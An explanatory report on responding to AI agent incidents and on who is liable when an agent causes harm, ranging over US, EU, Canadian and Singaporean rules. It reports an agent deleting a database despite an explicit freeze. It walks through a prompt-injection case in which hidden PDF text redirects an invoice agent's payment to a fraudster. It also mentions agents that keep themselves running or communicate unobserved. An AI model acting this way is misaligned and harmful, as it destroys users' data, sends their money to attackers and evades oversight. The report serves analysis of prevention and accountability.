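The agencies want organisations to write down in advance how they will respond to particular situations, and to build systems that can carry out those responses automatically. This makes sense for software that can do harm within minutes. They also advise organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate unobserved. A company that has just shut down an agent would therefore need to check for scheduled jobs and saved keys as well as running processes.

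Johnson reports that the guidance advises against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent and calls for senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies relied almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read.

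Its central term, "control incident", describes an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies or security measures. The deletion of Lemkin's database seems to qualify, since the agent ignored an explicit freeze. The €1,900 payment to the fraudster would not, because NIST, NSA and CISA count actions that result from a malicious prompt injection as instructed. The company would treat that payment as an ordinary security incident. The distinction helps staff find the cause, but they may be unable to make it in the first hour, when they know only that money is missing. The same four steps to cut off the agent apply in both cases.

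Parnes objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". NIST does ask AI developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents and to coordinate with the parties affected, but both measures depend on the developer, and the guidance is voluntary. A victim may not know which developer to contact, and its own log may contain only requests from an unfamiliar address.

The objection is therefore fair about whom the guidance serves, but victims do have some advice. NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, already applies to a company that has been broken into by a person or an agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists plans to update that guide, work on collecting evidence, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until then, a company that suspects an outside agent should save its logs before they expire,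 cancel any credentials the agent may have copied, and ask the operator of the network address to preserve its records.

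## Assigning responsibility for harm an agent causes

Suppose the company set up its invoice agent without the read-only supplier record that would have stopped the fraud. The agent takes a new account number from the white text in the PDF and asks the finance manager to approve a €1,900 payment. The manager's phone shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not the account. The manager approves, the money goes to the fraudster, and the real supplier is still unpaid.

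The company has to work out which system acted, who could have prevented the harm, and who must pay for it. When a careless driver hits a parked car, the driver is usually the answer to all three questions. Here the invoice agent acted, but several people and companies could have prevented the payment, and the agent has no money to pay for the harm.

A perfect log would show which system acted, but not that the agent's developer decided against a check on new accounts, or that the IT department turned down the manager's request for one. Who owes €1,900 depends on contracts and law, so even a full record of those decisions would not settle it.

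Better records still help a victim find somebody to hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared systems outside the agents themselves. Some would tie an agent's actions to a user or company, and others would detect harmful actions and reverse them. Reversal may be more valuable to the invoice company, since there would be little to dispute if the bank could recall the payment within an hour.

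Ramil and colleagues claim that their identity scheme can support "complex liability assignment". A signed delegation would prove that the finance manager gave the agent its authority, but not that the manager should pay for a flaw in software that somebody else wrote. Their idea of tying collateral to an agent's actions is more useful to a victim, because it sets money aside. Flanagan makes the smaller claim that knowing who was involved, and with what authority, would presumably help someone decide who should bear the consequences.

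### Who could have prevented the payment

At least six parties had some chance to stop the €1,900 payment or make it less likely:

| Party | What it could have done | What limits its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the finance manager) | Refused the request, or asked which account it was for | The screen did not show the account |
| The company running the agent | Allowed payments only to accounts in the supplier record | It may have relied on the developer's default settings |
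| The agent's developer | Built in that rule and displayed the account on the approval screen | It cannot keep each customer's supplier record accurate |
| The model's developer | Trained the model to resist hidden instructions better | No known training stops every such attack, and it did not choose what the agent could pay |
| The operating system's maker | Very little, since the agent used a connection it was allowed to use | It would matter more if a sandbox had failed |
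| The receiving bank | Compared the supplier's name with the account holder's, or frozen a suspicious account | It never receives the invoice |

The party that could have prevented a harmful payment at the lowest cost may not be the one closest to it. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same invoice agent, and each would have to spend €200 to add a check on new accounts, for a total of €200,000. If the developer could add the check once for €20,000, it would make sense to give the developer that duty. The companies would still have to keep their supplier records correct, because the developer cannot do that for them.

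The finance manager is the easiest person to blame, because the log contains a signed approval with the manager's name and the exact time. Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even when that person had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft with unreliable speed readings.

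Elish relies on case histories, which cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed, and operators are sometimes careless. But her argument applies well to approval requests. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86% failed to refuse a plainly dangerous command. If most people would make the same mistake, disciplining one manager will not prevent the next loss. Good logging can make the unfairness worse, because it records the manager's tap on the screen but not the meeting where the developer decided what the screen would show.

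### Contracts made by software

The main US rules on automated contracts are older than language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that initiate or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each step. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, notes that every state except New York has adopted the act.

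The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state-law version of the model text, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the invoice agent orders 1,000 toner cartridges from a supplier's sales agent when the office needs 100, the company can't escape the contract merely because no person read the order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the act also suggests a consumer's purchase through an AI agent can be valid.

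UETA's relief for errors mostly helps people who deal with someone else's electronic agent. A person who makes a mistake in such a transaction can sometimes cancel it if the software offered no chance to correct the mistake. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This doesn't help a company whose own agent made the error. South and colleagues point out that the company may still be able to cancel if it and the supplier had agreed on a security procedure that the supplier failed to use. For example, if the supplier had agreed to confirm any order over 500 units but didn't, the company could have grounds to cancel an order containing an error that confirmation would have caught. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

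UETA's model text does not cover the part of US commercial law that governs bank transfers. The act may therefore determine whether the company bought the toner, but not who bears the loss when the invoice agent sends €1,900 to the wrong account.

### Why the law of agency does not treat an AI agent as an agent

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains how the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, applies to computer programs. Only a person, which includes a company, can be a principal or an agent in the legal sense. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

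This can leave a company with fewer defenses when its software causes harm than when its employees do. An employer may avoid paying for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", a legal term for conduct outside the job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program cannot go on a frolic, even if it does something its user never expected. DeMott wrote before AI agents could plan their own work, and a court might find the comparison with a fax machine strained. But the appeals court in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also treated a shopping agent as its user's tool.

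Under the doctrine of apparent authority, agency law also protects outsiders who reasonably believe that somebody can act for a company, if the company's own conduct gave them that impression. In one case DeMott describes, a man used an email address at a company's domain to arrange a purchase of scrap railway cars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The court held that the address alone did not make the company responsible. If courts apply similar reasoning to AI agents, a supplier who gets an unusual order from "invoice-agent" at the company's domain should not assume that the company stands behind it. South and colleagues argue that a signed delegation would let the supplier check the agent's authority.

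Scholars still find agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with, both central to the legal relationship. Suppose the firm that supplies the invoice agent earns a fee whenever a customer pays early. The agent could pay every invoice correctly and within every limit, yet pay early to benefit that firm at the customer's expense.

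Kolt (2026) uses agency law in the same way but doubts that its usual remedies will work. The incentives, monitoring and enforcement that employers use to influence staff may fail with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. If so, liability has to change the behaviour of the people and companies around the agent.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights. The site's chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the site, they could not claim it after the trip. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

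In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

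The same reasoning could apply to the invoice company. If its agent emailed a supplier promising payment within five days, and the supplier relied on that promise to take on a rush order, the company could hardly disown the email by arguing that software wrote it.

The case is a limited precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. It concerned false information, not an action such as a payment. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, so the decision did not make Air Canada liable for every error. A company that could show careful testing might have a defence.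 Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, supporters of the bill included the state's federation of labour unions. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

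The law removes one defence but does not make anybody automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the company sued the agent's developer in California over the €1,900, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to make the payment, but it could argue that the company had ignored written advice to restrict payments to known accounts. It would have trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable, because security agencies have warned about prompt injection for years.

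The section treats developers and users alike, so it doesn't help a court decide which of them is responsible. Its main effect is to keep the argument focused on what people did.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The broadest new law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It imposes liability without fault, so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

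A company becomes a manufacturer by developing a product or by selling it under its own name. A firm that rents a model, builds it into an invoice program and puts its brand on the program is therefore a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also explains. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model's developer, can be liable too. The victim may claim the full amount from any of the liable parties and leave them to divide it among themselves, and a contract cannot take that right away.

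Two rules fit agents particularly well. A manufacturer remains liable if an outsider exploits a weakness that made the product defective, so the developer of an unsafe agent could not escape liability by blaming whoever wrote the malicious text. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a needed security update, though a court may reduce the compensation if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

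None of this helps the invoice company recover its €1,900, because only natural persons can claim and lost money alone does not count as damage. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. Someone whose home assistant deletes the family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup exists. If the same assistant sent that person's savings to a fraudster, the directive alone would give no right to compensation.

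The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. A substantially modified product counts as essentially new, and courts may have to decide whether replacing an agent's model is such a modification.

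Each member state also has to pass its own law. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

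Another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei in October about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over reviving them. For now, liability for a purely financial loss like the invoice company's depends on contracts and national law.

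### Who pays the €1,900

The company bears the loss first, because paying a stranger does not normally settle its debt to the supplier. The fraudster owes the company the money but will probably be impossible to find. The company can then try to recover its loss from the other parties, though its chances vary a lot from one party to another.

The finance manager should rarely have to pay. Many countries limit what an employer can recover from an employee for an ordinary mistake, and this manager had no way to verify the account shown on the screen.

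The company's best option is to claim against the agent's developer if the developer promised that the agent would pay only verified accounts. However, software contracts often cap the developer's liability, sometimes at a few months' fees. If the company pays €100 a month and the cap is three months' fees, it can recover at most €300 of its €1,900 loss.

A claim against the model's developer would be harder to win. The company may have no contract with the developer, and would have to show that the model was more vulnerable to this kind of attack than it should have been, when every language model is vulnerable to some. A claim against the operating system's maker would fail on these facts, because the system correctly carried out a permitted connection.

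The banks' liability depends on a check of the payee's name. Since October 2025, the EU's instant payments regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer payers a check that the payee's name matches the name on the account. If the company's bank failed to do this and the money went to the wrong account as a result, the bank has to refund the company. The bank can then recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank caused the failure. If the check produced a warning and the agent's software ignored it, the company bears the loss. Businesses that send payments in batches can opt out of the check, so the company should make sure that nobody has opted out on its behalf.

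A consumer may be in a worse position because they are both the user and the party running the agent. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts, according to Hong (2026) in *'You don't want rogue agents'*. By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In these warnings, the banks are stating the position they intend to argue. They have an obvious interest in the answer, and a court or regulator could disagree.

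### Dividing duties before anything goes wrong

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, advises organisations to assign responsibility in advance. It recommends dividing duties among the leaders who decide what an agent is for, the teams that build and test it, the security staff and the people who use it. Contracts should settle the duties of outside parties, such as model developers and agent suppliers. Under the framework, people remain accountable even when an agent works on its own.

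The framework is voluntary and does not determine who owes damages. It is useful because it makes somebody responsible for each safeguard while there is still time to add it. In the invoice case, the company might agree in writing that the developer must show the account number on every approval request, the IT department must enforce the list of known accounts, and the finance manager must review changes to that list. After a fraud, the company could then find out who had neglected their duty.

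A written duty is of little use if the person assigned it lacks the power to carry it out, such as a sponsor who cannot switch the agent off. A developer with many small customers may also refuse to negotiate. The company should then treat the developer's liability cap as part of the price. If the agent can lose €20,000 in a day and the developer will cover only €300, the company would have to cover the other €19,700 itself.

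### Proposals for new liability rules

The simplest proposal is to make whoever deploys an agent liable for the harm it does. The deployer chooses the task, sets the limits and gets the benefit, and a victim can usually identify the deployer without understanding the software. However, a deployer often cannot inspect or repair the model. If a flaw costs 1,000 small companies €1,900 each, or €1.9 million in total, the developer still has little reason to fix it unless customers leave or sue.

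Sharing liability according to control answers that objection. A court might find the invoice company 60% responsible for failing to restrict accounts and the agent's developer 40% responsible for the approval screen, so they would pay €1,140 and €760 respectively. This seems fairer, but somebody has to prove the percentages, and an expert witness could easily cost more than the sum in dispute. The EU directive avoids part of this problem by letting the victim collect the full amount from one liable party first. Doing this and then dividing the liability among the companies looks like the best general rule for harm to outsiders, who had no control.

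Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available to pay for harm. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register for advanced robots. Insurers could also reward precautions with lower premiums. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing €20,000 through its agent, an expected loss of €400. If a limit on payments to new accounts reduces the possible loss to €1,900, the expected loss falls to €38.

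Insurers would first need reliable figures for the chances of harm, but companies have used agents like this for only a short time. Losses could also arrive together, because one new attack might work against every agent that uses the same model, whereas faulty brakes on one car don't cause accidents in a thousand others. Compulsory registration is cheaper than insurance and helps a victim find the operator, but it doesn't provide compensation if the operator is bankrupt.

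The most radical proposal is to give AI systems legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that future AIs with goals that conflict with people's should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Using game theory, they argue that if such an AI has no rights, both it and humanity may do best by attacking first, since neither can rely on the other's promises. Enforceable contracts would let them trade, which would give both sides something to lose from a conflict.

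The argument holds only if the AI gains more from trade than it could take by force, and if courts can still enforce judgments against it. A sufficiently powerful AI might not meet either condition. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already raised a more practical objection to legal personhood for machines in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warned that people could use an artificial person to shield themselves from liability, and that victims might be unable to hold it to account.

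That objection is decisive for the invoice agent. Suppose the law made the agent a person and the company gave it €500 of its own. A supplier with a €1,900 claim against the agent could collect only €500, while the company that chose the agent's task and limits kept the savings from using it. Owners of ordinary companies also have limited liability, but legislators attached duties to it, such as keeping accounts and appointing directors who can face penalties. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AIs that could own and lose things on their own behalf, and it is not a reason to let a company pass its debts to its invoice agent.
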